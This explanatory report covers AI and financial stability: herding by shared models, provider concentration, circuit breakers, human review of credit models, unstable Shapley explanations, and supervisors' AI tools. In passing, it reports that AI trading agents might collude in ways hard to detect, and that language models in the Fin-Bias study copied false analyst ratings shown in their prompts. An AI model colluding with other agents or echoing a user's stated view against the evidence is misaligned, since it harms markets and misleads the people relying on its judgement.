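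The speed of a run matters because rescues take time. Suppose a bank has enough cash to pay out 30% of its deposits. If customers withdraw 10% a day, the central bank has three days to check the bank's collateral and arrange a loan. If customers' AI agents withdraw 10% an hour, it has three hours. The run on Silicon Valley Bank showed that depositors can already move very fast without such agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if every system did what its owner intended.

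In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), an external member of the same committee, explored two ways firms' AI models could threaten financial stability. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, the speech concerned "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous systems that human traders may not fully understand. Such agents could make an outside shock worse, or collude with each other in ways that are hard to detect. Hall warned that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong. That gives them a reason to test their own agents, but they can't test how those agents would interact with a competitor's.

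The journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous agents could also threaten liquidity, the ability to buy and sell quickly without moving the price much.

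The "flash crash" of May 2010 shows that all of this can happen without modern AI. Ross and colleagues describe how trading algorithms that followed similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off American share prices. But prices recovered most of their losses the same day, so a fast fall doesn't have to become a crisis. It does lasting harm mainly when firms have to sell before prices recover, for instance because they have borrowed against their shares.

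AI could also steady markets. The Bank of England acknowledged in April 2025 that AI could make markets more efficient. Ross and colleagues' simulation with accurate information supports this, as does Hansen and Lee's finding that language models rarely ignored their own signals. Firms can also act differently on the same forecast. If a shared model predicts a bad year for shares followed by a recovery, a fund that must repay its investors in six months should sell, while a pension fund with a thirty-year horizon may buy. The two funds can trade with each other, and the price need not fall far.

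The dispute therefore depends largely on whether these differences persist under stress. A pension fund that needs cash immediately has the same short horizon as everyone else, and risk limits make many firms sell together. I think it's plausible that both sides are right about different conditions. AI may reduce small errors in prices most of the time while making rare, shared errors more dangerous.

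### A few companies behind many firms

Firms that depend on the same AI provider can get into trouble together even if they use its models for unrelated tasks. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), in the November 2026 issue of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review*, studied how banks and asset managers use AI. The ECB found that the same technology could expose them to shared risks whether they used it for credit scoring, fraud detection or managing portfolios, according to *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026). If the provider's systems stop working, one bank can't score loans and another can't check payments for fraud.

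A precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once, even without a technical fault, according to UK Finance, a trade body for British banks. A faulty security update can do the same, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Firms may also lose trust in a model at the same time. Cecchetti and colleagues say users might run when they discover a flaw in a system they don't understand, and they list this among the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk. They rank the difficulty of monitoring AI as the most important of these features, followed by the concentration of providers and then the uniformity of models.

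Supervisors have limited power over these providers, because most AI developers are outside their remit. Britain has a regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. UK Finance notes that the Bank of England also expects firms to be resilient to failures at important suppliers that the regime doesn't cover.

Financial firms that are customers of an AI company may also invest in it or lend to it. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that the increasingly complex and circular financing of AI is deepening connections across the financial system. A bank that has lent to an AI company and also uses that company's model for fraud checks could lose money on the loan and lose access to the model in the same week.

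### What supervisors can measure

In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms behave, published a survey of firms on AI agents. According to Business Quarter, 80% of those who answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. (A firm can be in several groups.) Because these figures count firms rather than money, the 2% could account for a tiny share of trading or a large one. The figures also don't show whether the firms' agents run on the same model.

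A vendor inventory fills part of that gap. Each firm lists the model behind every important task, the company that supplies it, that company's own suppliers, and how long a replacement would take. The supervisor can then measure concentration by adding up the squares of the providers' shares of a task. If three providers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Since 1/0.38 is about 2.6, the market is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal providers. The inventory has to cover the whole supply chain, because five products with different names may all run on one language model.

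To measure how alike models behave, rather than just count their providers, a supervisor could send many firms the same scenarios, record what each firm's system would do, and calculate the correlations as Ross and colleagues did. They call for such audits alongside tests of individual models. The scenarios should include severe stress and false news, since systems that differ in calm conditions may act alike in a panic. Firms should run them on the systems they actually use, with their own instructions and risk limits, because these can make copies of the same model behave differently or different models behave alike.

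Authorities have begun to build the tools for this. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), run with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will simulate a market in which language models act as portfolio managers. It will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules and look for what makes their decisions more or less alike. The Bank of England told parliament in April that it was not taking a "wait-and-see" approach and that its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was also considering a stress test. A simulation can show which features of an agent's design encourage correlated decisions, but not how often real firms use them.

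Supervisors can also measure how much firms' holdings overlap. A simple way to compare two portfolios is to take the smaller of their two percentages in each asset and add these up. If one fund has 50% in technology stocks, 30% in government bonds and 20% in cash, and another has 40% in technology stocks, 10% in government bonds and 50% in property, the overlap is 40% + 10% = 50%. This measure reveals crowded positions whatever caused them, including people copying each other. But the data often arrive weeks late, and two funds with no overlap now may still try to buy the same asset later.

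These measures work best together. If firms had high overlap, used the same model and had systems that responded alike in tests, a supervisor would have much stronger grounds for action than any one of these findings would provide. A firm can't do this work itself, because it doesn't know what its competitors hold or which models they use. In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) describes them as a way to help firms manage AI's risks responsibly. But a firm can test and govern its own model well and still add to a correlation that only a supervisor can see.

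### Pausing the whole market

In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of market-wide guardrails. Like circuit breakers or kill switches, these would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden presented the idea as a question for research, not as a plan.

The United States already has circuit breakers for its stock market. Trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. A pause gives people time to find out whether the news is true. In Ross and colleagues' market with misleading commentary, a pause would have helped only if someone had used it to correct the commentary, because otherwise the same models would have resumed the same trades.

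A pause in trading also has drawbacks. Traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins, and those who can't sell shares may sell bonds instead, which spreads the fall to another market. Someone who needs cash for a payment that afternoon may not be able to get it.

A kill switch for AI traders alone is harder to design. Exchanges would need to know which orders come from AI, including those a person approves with a click. The switch would also remove AI traders that are buying. If AI traders provide much of the market's liquidity, switching them off could deepen the fall it was meant to stop.

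Breeden also suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. That would be difficult because, as Danielsson points out, the practical objectives for the whole system are mostly unknown before a crisis. Cecchetti and colleagues propose more conventional measures, including stronger circuit breakers, revised capital and liquidity requirements, and changes to how central banks lend in a crisis. The lending changes address the problem of speed, because a central bank that has checked a bank's collateral in advance can lend within the hour, whether the run came from people or machines. Measures like this don't require proof that AI was to blame, so they are a safer first step than a switch aimed at AI.

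### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI-related shares fell sharply in October and November 2026. In August, Bailey had warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction. In mid-November, the FSB's members discussed the rapid growth of debt behind AI investment, which could lead to defaults if AI companies earn less than investors expect (日本時事新聞, *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先*, 2026). These warnings concern investment in AI companies rather than the use of AI in trading.

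The Bank of England's November report attributes the autumn's volatility partly to repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn. It finds that existing vulnerabilities amplified some market moves, but that little of this spread between markets. Its clearest example is in bonds, where hedge funds cutting their borrowing helped push up yields on French government debt. The Bank notes that many of these funds use similar strategies in several countries. Borrowing and similar strategies are enough to explain this correlated behaviour.

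That explanation doesn't show whether automated trading made the fall in shares worse. Prices alone can't show it either, because shares can fall just as far when many investors correctly understand bad news as when many copies of a model misread it. Investigators would need records that link each order to the system that placed it and the information that prompted it. They could then check whether firms that used the same model sold in more similar ways than other firms with similar holdings.

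Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. If that was still true in the autumn, AI agents probably did not place a large share of the orders. But older trading algorithms may have done so, and human traders who sold by hand may have reached the same view after reading research from the same model.

### When the supervisor uses the same model

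Supervisors are supposed to catch what banks miss, and this works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a bank's model fails to recognise a dangerous loan book with probability $m$, the supervisor's model fails equally often, and their failures have correlation $r$. The probability that both fail is

$$m^2+r\,m(1-m)$$

The first term is the probability that two independent models both fail, and the second is the covariance between the failures. If $m$ is 10% and the failures are independent, both models miss 1% of dangerous loan books, so the supervisor catches nine out of ten of those that banks miss. With a correlation of 0.48, both miss 5.3%, and the supervisor catches fewer than half. If the supervisor uses an identical model with identical data, it catches none. (The 0.48 comes from trading decisions, so it is only an illustration here.)

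Ross and colleagues cite research finding that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes one model less useful for checking another. When a supervisor's model agrees with the bank's, an examiner may feel more confident without noticing that the second assessment has added little or nothing.

The danger is greatest for the system as a whole. If the thirty banks and their supervisor all rely on one model, the supervisor's check fails in the same year that every bank is short of capital.

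Buying a model from a different company may help, but if Ross and colleagues are right about capability, it won't be enough. The supervisor also needs information that the bank's model never had, such as an examiner's own reading of a random sample of loan files. A much simpler method, such as the four-question tree for fragile banks, can also serve as a check because it fails in different ways. For example, a bank's reassuring explanation of its low capital might lead a language model to rate the bank as safer, but it would not change the tree's answer.

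## What happens when a person reviews a model's assessment

A reviewer who has read the loan files can catch mistakes that two similar models would both make, but may also overturn assessments that were right. Take a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, yes or no, and is right with probability $p$. If a reviewer overturns a share $a$ of its wrong answers and a share $b$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by

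$$(1-p)a-pb$$

Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 assessments right, a reviewer who overturns 5% of those introduces 45 errors, and so must correct more than 45 of the model's 100 errors to improve accuracy. If the model gets 980 right, the same reviewer introduces 49 errors and has only 20 to correct, so the review lowers accuracy even if it catches all 20.

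Put another way, accuracy improves only if more than half of the overrides are right. Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, though, and lenders don't. If a default costs £10,000 and a good loan earns £1,000, overturning approvals pays as long as more than one in eleven of the rejected borrowers would have defaulted. A reviewer who is usually wrong can therefore still save money. (A well-designed model would already allow for these costs, which leaves the reviewer less to gain.)

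A reviewer shows automation bias by accepting a machine's output when their own information should have led them to reject it, and this lowers $a$. Unwarranted distrust of the machine raises $b$. A manager who only tells reviewers to be more sceptical will probably raise both $a$ and $b$, and if the model is accurate, the effect of raising $b$ can easily be larger.

### A slider for lenders

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model. The 428 lenders were companies that let customers pay for goods later. All used Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders got a slider to raise or lower that limit, and were told to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

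The lenders with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, and late payments in their portfolios fell by 13% more than in the other group. They moved credit from the highest-scoring customers to lower-scoring ones, mostly through many small cuts and a few large increases, and did not lend more in total. Since late payments fell anyway, the lenders seem to have known which lower-scoring customers were less risky than their scores indicated.

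The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts, and it made late payments worse among customers that many lenders were competing for. Orders rose much more in the slider group, so those lenders may have accepted more risk to win business, but the data don't show which customers placed the orders.

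Costello and colleagues followed payments for only two months and counted late payment as default, so the experiment can't show how the loans would have fared in a recession. Lenders without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, and before the experiment the average loan differed from it by 62%, so the comparison was not with a machine acting alone. The result supports giving lenders somewhat more discretion over obscure borrowers, but it doesn't show that people improve on the model in general.

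### When the model is better than the reviewer

In most other experiments, a person and a machine together did worse than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

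| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| – where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| – in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

The first row matters to a bank that must legally keep a person in the decision, because it shows that AI usually helps that person. The fourth row gives less support for adding a reviewer to improve a strong model.

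One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows why the result depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. If the two made independent mistakes, they would have disagreed about nearly half the reviews, and the AI would have been right in 69% of those disagreements. To improve on the AI's accuracy, people would have needed to recognise the other 31%, which is unlikely when they do only slightly better than guessing at the task itself.

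The same researchers also asked people to classify pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81%, and people working with the AI scored 90%. By the formula above, the people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes (0.17/0.27), and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

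Results varied enormously between the studies behind these averages, few of which resembled bank supervision, and the AI systems they tested are now at least three years old. Newer models are more accurate, which makes the reviewer's job harder. In car lending, for example, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found in a randomised experiment that algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting, with 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but fell behind on complex ones. A bank that automates the simple loans and leaves the complex ones to people may therefore be giving people the loans on which they do worst relative to the machine, unless they can find information the machine doesn't have.

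Vaccaro and colleagues would rather divide the work and give the AI only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their average gain was too uncertain to show that it works. In an examination, for example, a model could score the accounts while the examiner interviews management, instead of both scoring the whole bank.

### Soft information and tired reviewers

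At a small-business lender in China, loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought loan officers back to work alongside the system, partly because a new cap on interest rates limited how much more it could charge risky borrowers, and partly because it wanted to lend to customers for whom soft information mattered more.

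*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied loans that a company approved in 2024. An AI system used machine-learning methods such as boosted decision trees to analyse over 20,000 variables and recommend whether to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then met online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who had handled the application, and made the final decision. On average, the officers' terms earned more than the AI's would have.

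The officers added more value when their notes contained soft information, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why a lawsuit had arisen. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town or lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. They also did worse at peak hours and around national holidays, which the researchers take as signs of fatigue. The same was true when officers asked for figures the AI had already processed, which the researchers take as a sign of distrust.

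The standard deviation of the officers' contribution was about 6% of the amount borrowed. The measures of soft information were worth roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of that amount, while conflicts of interest cost 0.6% to 1%, and distrust and fatigue cost 0.2% to 1.4%. These effects are all small compared with the overall variation, but the harmful ones are mostly larger than the helpful ones.

Chen and colleagues had to calculate what the AI's terms would have earned, since no borrower received them. They also looked only at approved loans, so the average leaves out good applicants whom the officers turned away. Their measure can't detect automation bias, because the difference in profit is zero whenever an officer accepts the AI's terms, even if the officer had good reason to object. Records of overrides generally have this problem, because they don't show whether an officer who accepted the terms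 had reviewed them carefully.

Halfway through 2024, the company began counting defaults in its officers' evaluations. Soft information then became more valuable and conflicts of interest did less damage, much as the experiment with Indian loan officers described earlier would suggest. But distrust and fatigue did more harm. Officers who must answer for bad loans may rely more on their own judgement even when they are tired or the model is better. The officers also had half an hour per case, whereas an examiner who approves two hundred recommendations in a four-hour morning has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to discover anything the model lacks.

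### The few overrides that help

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and only some saw the algorithm's rationale. Decisions made by people and the algorithm together were better than those made by either alone.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from fairly few cases where evaluators corrected it. When evaluators disagreed too often, decisions got worse, as the formula predicts for an accurate model. They did best when they objected to recommendations that seemed self-contradictory. An example would be a recommendation to reject someone that listed a spotless repayment record as a main reason. Seeing the rationale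 didn't make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made their objections more accurate. They rejected fewer good applicants without approving many more bad ones.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a similar pattern from a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators improved most when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. Reviewers can more easily doubt an explanation when they have other information to compare it with.

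A reviewer can also change how others treat an assessment without improving it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank and gave customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI with a human banker who had the final say. Involving the banker did not make the advice worse, but it made customers more likely to follow it, especially when the decision was risky. Their beliefs about the quality of the advice did not explain this. The customers ended up better off because the advice was worth following, but a risk committee that trusts a bad assessment because an experienced colleague signed it would not benefit.

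### Seeing the score first

Most reviewers see the model's score before they form a view of their own, so the score can anchor their judgement. A score is a much more persuasive starting point than the irrelevant numbers that Kahneman and Tversky studied. Credit2B's slider began at the model's recommendation, so a lender who did nothing accepted it. Costello and colleagues didn't test a blank box, so nobody knows how much further from the recommendation lenders would have moved if they had started with one.

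Suppose an examiner would have estimated a bank's property losses at 10%, but sees a model's estimate of 6% first and settles on 8%. The recorded gap is then 2 points instead of 4. If the supervisor investigates only gaps of 3 points or more, they will miss a disagreement that deserved attention, because the examiner anchored on the model's estimate.

Moving halfway isn't necessarily a mistake. If the model's estimate $m$ and the examiner's own estimate $h$ have independent errors, each with variance $s^2$, then $(m+h)/2$ has an error variance of only $s^2/2$. The trouble comes when the supervisor treats the examiner's 8% as a separate opinion and averages it with the model's 6%. That average is

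$$\frac{1}{2}m+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{m+h}{2}=\frac{3}{4}m+\frac{1}{4}h$$

with an error variance of $\frac{9}{16}s^2+\frac{1}{16}s^2=0.625s^2$, a quarter more than it should be. The model has in effect voted twice. If the examiner writes down the 10% before seeing the score, the supervisor can see the full disagreement and decide how much weight each estimate deserves. Cao and colleagues' combined share-price forecasts had this advantage, because the analysts had made their forecasts without the machine.

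### When the model sees the person's answer

Having the person judge first doesn't help if their view then goes into the model's prompt. Hu and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Fin-Bias* with 8,868 analyst reports, each of which opened with a sentence rating a company bullish, neutral or bearish. They asked 19 language models to rate each company from three versions of the report: one with the analyst's rating, one without the opening sentence, and one with a false rating in its place.

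| Model | Same rating as the analyst, rating hidden | Same rating as the analyst, rating shown | Same as a false rating, when shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B (2024) | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

A model might match a false rating by coincidence, so the last column needs a baseline. With the rating hidden, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst in 12.6% of cases, so it could have matched a false rating at most that often. When it saw the false rating, it matched it in 33.5% of cases, although the other 4,000 or so words and word fragments in the report were unchanged. There is no sign that false ratings affected Gemma 7B. On average, the 19 models matched the false rating in about 38% of cases.

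A model's agreement is less informative when the model has already seen the examiner's rating. GPT-5.1 agreed with genuine ratings 94.6% of the time and with false ones 33.5% of the time, so its agreement multiplies the odds that a rating is genuine by 94.6/33.5, or about 2.8. If it had not seen the rating, the factor would have been at least 87.4/12.6, or about 6.9. An examiner who types "I think this bank deserves a 2" before asking a language model for a second opinion therefore learns much less from the answer.

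Hu and Zhao also checked the ratings against later share returns. The analysts were right about 33% of the time, and GPT-5.1 was right 33.0% of the time with their ratings and 33.6% without. Answering "neutral" every time would have been more accurate, since 40% of the shares were neutral by the researchers' definition. Because neither the analysts nor the model showed much skill, the test can show that models copy opinions, but it provides little evidence of how much copying harms investment decisions when the opinions are good.

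### Explanations that change

A reviewer who doubts a score will want to know the reasons for it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that giving people explanations made no significant difference on average. One possible reason, based on research from the Bank of England, is that the explanations may be unreliable.

In *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) trained many neural networks on the same records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The networks differed only in details such as their size and the random numbers that started their training. They explained each network's predictions with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. On a scale from 0 to 100, average similarity was 73.9 for the networks' predictions and 52.8 for their explanations. The customer's latest repayment status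 was the most important input in 34% of the networks and the least important in another 34%. The customer's sex was the most important input in 9%.

A bank could therefore train several networks and show its reviewers whichever one had the most respectable explanation, a temptation Kumar and colleagues warn about. Logistic regression was about as accurate as the networks, and its explanations stayed stable.

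The evidence is weaker than these figures make it look. The researchers scaled the two similarity scores separately, setting 0 at the least similar pair of networks and 100 at the most similar, so 73.9 and 52.8 are not quite comparable. The networks were also right only 78–80% of the time, while predicting that no customer would default would have been right 77.9% of the time. Networks that have learned so little may have no stable basis for their predictions. The same result would be more worrying in models that clearly beat that baseline.

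Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, avoided this problem by inventing their data, so that they knew which inputs mattered. They work in the Bank's model-review division. They generated 50,000 rows with 50 inputs, trained four kinds of model, and compared the true order of importance with the order given by four popular explanation methods, including Shapley values. They repeated this 500 times and measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

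$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an input's two ranks and $n$ is the number of inputs. If an explanation puts the five most important inputs in the order 2, 3, 1, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 8 and $\rho$ is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The most important input has dropped to third place.

Agreement was close to 1 when the inputs were independent, but median agreement mostly fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were mildly correlated, with a typical correlation of 0.2. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, and inputs that hardly mattered took its place. Real loan data contain many such correlations, for example between loan size and monthly payment.

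Part of the disagreement may come from the models rather than the explanations. If a model relies on the monthly payment as a stand-in for the size of the loan, an explanation that ranks the payment first describes the model correctly but is misleading about what causes default. A reviewer needs to know whether the explanation is meant to show what the model used, which matters when checking for discrimination, or what causes default, which matters when advising the borrower.

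Explanations can also change when the model doesn't. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an example in which two runs of the same explanation method, on the same trained credit model and applicant, shared none of their top three reasons. The method estimates Shapley values from random samples, so a larger sample should reduce this variation. It won't remove differences caused by retraining, which may affect simple models too. *EvoXplain* (2025) found that repeated training could produce distinct groups of explanations even for logistic regression, although its data concerned breast cancer and criminal reoffending rather than credit.

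This is consistent with the loan experiments in which explanations helped. Evaluators there used the algorithm's reasons to spot recommendations that didn't make sense, and an explanation can help with that even if it doesn't describe the model accurately. Such an explanation is riskier when a reviewer reads a plausible list of reasons and stops checking. Cickovic and Serafino suggest varying a model's inputs and examining how its output changes. For example, a reviewer can test whether income matters by raising the applicant's income by 10% and seeing whether the score changes.

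### Learning which overrides were right

Reviewers can learn when to trust a model only if they find out how its assessments turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that participants were told the right answers in only ten. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

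When people got explanations but no feedback, the person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g$ = −0.31). When people got both, the combination tended to do better ($g$ = 0.3), though the uncertainty range included a small loss. No study in the collection assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. Still, it is plausible, because overrides improve accuracy only if they are right more than half the time, and feedback shows reviewers whether theirs are, and in which kinds of case.

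Such feedback is hard to get in finance. A loan may take years to default, and the reviewer may have changed jobs by then. If the reviewer overturns an approval, the bank makes no loan and nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid. The overrides that reviewers remember will be those where they approved a loan that went bad, which could teach them to reject too many applicants. An examiner who overrides a model's assessment of a whole bank has even less to learn from, because a warning that prevents a failure can look like a false alarm, as with early-warning models.

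## How supervisors use AI in their own work

Examiners increasingly have to judge assessments from their own authority's software as well as from banks' models. Suptech, the technology supervisors use in their work, goes back to the 1990s, when authorities began to analyse banks' financial ratios remotely between inspections. Newer tools can also process text, which makes up much of what a bank sends its supervisor.

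### From search to early warning

New examiners spend a lot of time looking for the rule that applies to a case. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) surveyed 42 authorities for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute and described several that were building chatbots to help find it. These chatbots search the authority's own rules for passages related to the examiner's question and pass them to a language model. The model writes an answer that cites the passages, so the examiner can check the answer against the original text.

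Other tools process the documents that firms send in. One authority receives long audit reports on payment companies as scans, slides and tables. Its tool extracts the text, summarises it by topic and sorts the companies by how well they comply, which helps staff choose whom to examine next. Another authority was developing a tool that would use the minutes of a bank's board meetings to measure how much each director dominates the discussion. This could quantify some of the soft information that American examiners use to score a bank's management, although the bank's own secretary writes the minutes and can leave arguments out.

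*Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision* (Hoppe, 2025) describes the tools of the ECB's supervisory arm. Inspectors can use Athena to translate a bank's documents and answer questions about them, with references to the sources. STAR flags outliers in the figures that banks submit for stress tests. OSICredit uses machine learning to pick out loan files that inspectors may want to read, from portfolios that can cover millions of borrowers. Delphi gathers news and market data about individual banks, and the SPOT index scores news about risks to the whole euro area.

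Early-warning tools flag firms that may be getting into trouble. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) reports that the Federal Reserve's tool applies statistics to hundreds of figures from banks' accounts. Most of the generative AI that authorities were already using in early 2025 did more routine work, such as drafting inspection reports and letters to firms.

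### A board appointment at the ECB

Most decisions in European banking supervision concern whether someone is fit to be a bank's director or hold another key post. Since late 2023, staff have widely used a tool called Heimdall for these cases:

1. The bank fills in a questionnaire about its candidate and submits it through an online portal.
2. Heimdall translates the answers into English and flags possible problems, using a set of evaluation criteria.
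3. Staff at the ECB and the national supervisor assess the candidate. They can look up past cases and compare banks. **A person decides** how much each flag matters.
4. The supervisor approves or rejects the candidate, or approves with conditions. **A person decides** this too.
5. The portal informs the bank, which can use it to follow up on any conditions.

Suppose Heimdall flags a candidate who already sits on four other boards. Staff might approve the appointment on condition that the candidate leaves one of them. Staff still make the decision, but the tool has already influenced where they look. They may well read a candidate with no flags more quickly, so the flags Heimdall misses matter as much as the ones it raises. Hoppe gives no error rate for either.

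The average assessment took 109 days in 2023 and 97 days in 2024, a fall of 11%. The timing fits Heimdall's arrival, but two yearly averages aren't enough to rule out other causes, such as extra staff or simpler cases. Hoppe also credits the tool with making decisions more consistent. That would reduce noise, a problem among bank examiners, but it would not remove any bias in the criteria.

### How many authorities use AI

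Surveys differ widely on how many supervisors use AI, mainly because they count different things. The widest counts cover suptech of any kind. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 171 authorities had live tools in 2024, up from 54 in 2022. CGAP's brief *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* cites the Cambridge SupTech Lab's figure of 197 authorities in 140 countries for 2025. It also reports that 85% of authorities in advanced economies use suptech, compared with 53% in emerging and developing ones. The brief's summary presents these percentages as use of AI, but its main text applies them to all suptech, which can be as simple as a program that checks a form for missing figures.

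Of the 42 authorities in Prenio's survey, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI, but only 12 were already using it. Only one had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process. Use has probably grown quickly since. In 2026, about three-quarters of 35 institutions used AI for supervision, up from 24% a year earlier, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*. Summarising documents was the most common use.

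Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) sets a higher bar. Only 20% of the 130 authorities it surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026 had moved beyond pilots to an advanced stage of adoption, half the share among financial firms. The survey also breaks down use by task:

| Task | In full use | In a pilot or development |
|---|---|---|
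| Detecting market misconduct | 9% | 22% |
| Inspections and other supervisory processes | 5% | 19% |
| Solvency and liquidity of single firms | 6% | 11% |
| Checking candidates for senior posts | 6% | 9% |
| Monitoring systemic risk | 4% | 16% |
| Stress tests of the whole system | 4% | 9% |

An authority can therefore count as a user of AI because its staff summarise documents with a chatbot, even if no important decision depends on a model. These tools may save time, but 63% of the authorities found it hard to measure what they gained from AI.

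### What happened after an alert in Brazil

Saving examiners time is useful, but supervision exists to change what banks do. Degryse and colleagues tested whether suptech helps to do this in Brazil, where the central bank has run an early-warning tool since the end of 2010.

The tool compares each institution with its own past and with similar institutions, and checks whether its figures are consistent. It might raise an alert if a bank's capital has dropped sharply while staying above the legal minimum, or if the deposits at its branches don't add up to the total it reports. Analysts in a monitoring unit describe the concern and pass it to a team of supervisors, who decide how to respond, with anything from an email to a visit. The supervisors impose no penalty and announce nothing publicly. The median case takes 25 days to resolve.

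The study covers 1,285 banks and other lenders, of which 204 were the subject of at least one such case between 2010 and 2022. It uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change at these lenders with the change at others over the same period:

$$y_{b,t}=\beta\,\text{Post}_{b,t}+\delta X_{b,t-1}+\alpha_b+\alpha_t+\varepsilon_{b,t}$$

Here $y_{b,t}$ is an outcome for bank $b$ in month $t$, such as problem loans as a share of assets. $\text{Post}$ equals 1 in the 24 months after a case begins and 0 otherwise. $\alpha_b$ captures lasting differences between banks, $\alpha_t$ captures events that affect all banks in a given month, $X$ contains controls such as size, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained. $\beta$ is the effect of a case on the outcome. If problem loans rose from 3.0% to 3.8% of assets at banks with a case, and from 3.0% to 3.2% at the rest, $\beta$ would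 be 0.6 percentage points, or 20% of the starting level.

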